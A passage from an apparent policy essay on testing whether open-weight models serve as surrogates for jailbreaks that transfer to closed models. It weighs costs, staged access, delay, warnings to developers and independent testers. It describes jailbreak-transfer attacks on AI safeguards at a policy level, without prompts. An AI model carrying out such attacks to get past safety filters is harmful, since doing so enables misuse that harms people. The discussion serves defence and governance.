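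Sending 150 attacks from each of three surrogates to four closed models, with five runs of each search, comes to 9,000 attacks. *AMT-X* reports a cost of seven cents for an automated attack of several messages, which would bring the fees to $630. Searches on the open models, plain requests, direct attacks and human checking would add to that, but the total should still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

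Comparing a new model only with the latest open models can miss an increase that builds up over several releases. Five releases in a row could each add three points and stay under a five-point limit, but together raise the success rate from 20% to 35%. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous capabilities, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. A transfer test could show the total change by always including one older surrogate.

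Passing a transfer test would not prove that a release is safe. Attackers can keep working on the weights for years, with methods that didn't exist when the developer ran its test. They can also fine-tune the model to imitate a closed one, which made some open models better surrogates in experiments by Angell and colleagues. Including one such imitation would make the test more realistic and harder to pass. Even so, current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in remarks that Zhang quotes.

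### The options short of withholding

If the test does find a substantial gain, the developer has several options besides keeping the weights private for good.

| Option | Main cost | Who bears it | Closed models it could protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Hosting the model, and a wait for the weights | Releasing developer and people who need their own copy | Any whose developers test during the wait |
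| Delay | Lost time and customers | Releasing developer and future users | Any whose developers use the time |
| Warning other developers | Staff time, and revealing a coming product | Releasing developer, then the companies that make the fixes | Those whose developers get the warning |
| Different safety training | More training, perhaps with weaker refusals | Releasing developer and anyone harmed by misuse | Only the releasing developer's own |
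| Stronger safeguards on the closed model | Computing, and more refusals of harmless requests | Closed developer and its customers | Only the one that has them, but against every kind of attack |

Warning closed developers before release probably does the most good for the effort involved. The releasing developer would already have the successful attacks from its test, and a closed developer can use a few examples to train a filter, as Peng and colleagues showed. The main difficulty is deciding how long to wait for fixes. The EU code offers a precedent from a similar problem. When independent evaluators find a flaw in a signatory's model, the signatory normally can't delay publication of the finding by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks.

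Delay without a warning achieves much less, because closed developers won't know what to fix. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss indefinitely in July 2025 over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, and released it on 5 August. The delay gave OpenAI a few more weeks to work on its own model. In that time, a closed developer could block a particular group of attacks, but probably couldn't retrain its model.

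Under staged access, the developer first offers the new model through an interface and publishes the weights later. In the meantime, other companies can test it against their own models, and attackers can practise on it only where its developer can watch. Closed models already go through something similar. On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, which its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) called a limited preview. The public launch followed on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Unlike the developer of a closed model, an open-weight developer can't reverse the last stage.

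A company that sells closed models could try to make its open model less like them. OpenAI apparently did this with the design of gpt-oss. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) on launch day said that OpenAI had used only publicly known architectural components. The article presents this as a way to avoid leaking intellectual property. It probably does little to reduce transfer, because architecture explains so little of it. Different refusal training might do more, but it could mean leaving OpenAI's best safety methods out of a model that anyone can download, to prevent a similarity that may not help attackers much.

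Stronger safeguards on the closed model work against attacks from any source, including direct attacks and attacks built on open models that are already public. The computing they require varies a great deal. Maginative reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some recent launches. Anthropic's latest classifier system adds only about 1%, although the two figures may not cover the same work. Safeguards also inconvenience the closed developer's customers when a filter refuses a harmless request.

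Permanently withholding a model has the largest downside, because outside researchers and users lose it entirely. Transfer could justify this if three conditions held: a test showed that the model made attacks much more successful against a closed model with dangerous abilities that no open model has, the closed model's developer couldn't fix the weakness, and no comparable surrogate seemed likely to appear soon. No published result meets all three. A result that met only the first would better justify a warning and a delay of some weeks.

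### When another company is exposed

OpenAI and Google publish open models and sell closed ones, so they would bear part of the damage if their open models made good surrogates. A company that publishes all its models has no closed model to protect. Suppose a month's delay would cost such a company $1 million and save a competitor $3 million. The delay would be worthwhile overall, but the company has no financial reason to agree to it unless the competitor pays or a government intervenes. Zhang notes that governments recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

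Neither the releasing company nor the closed developer can run a complete test alone. The releasing company has the new weights, but it can't see the closed model's filters, and the closed developer may ban its accounts for sending jailbreaks. The closed developer can turn its own filters on and off, but it usually can't get the weights until they are released. A third party with access to both could run the test. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Assessors with that sort of access could also hold another company's unreleased weights in confidence and report only the transfer rates.

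An independent tester would also guard against abuse by the closed developer, which has a commercial interest in finding that a competitor's model is dangerous. If the developer could block a release just by showing that some attacks transfer, it could block nearly any release. It should have to show that the new model adds to what attackers can already do, and that it has taken reasonable steps to protect its own model. If a direct attack costing $58 can break that model, as one did with Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's tests, the developer would have a weak case for asking others to delay a release.
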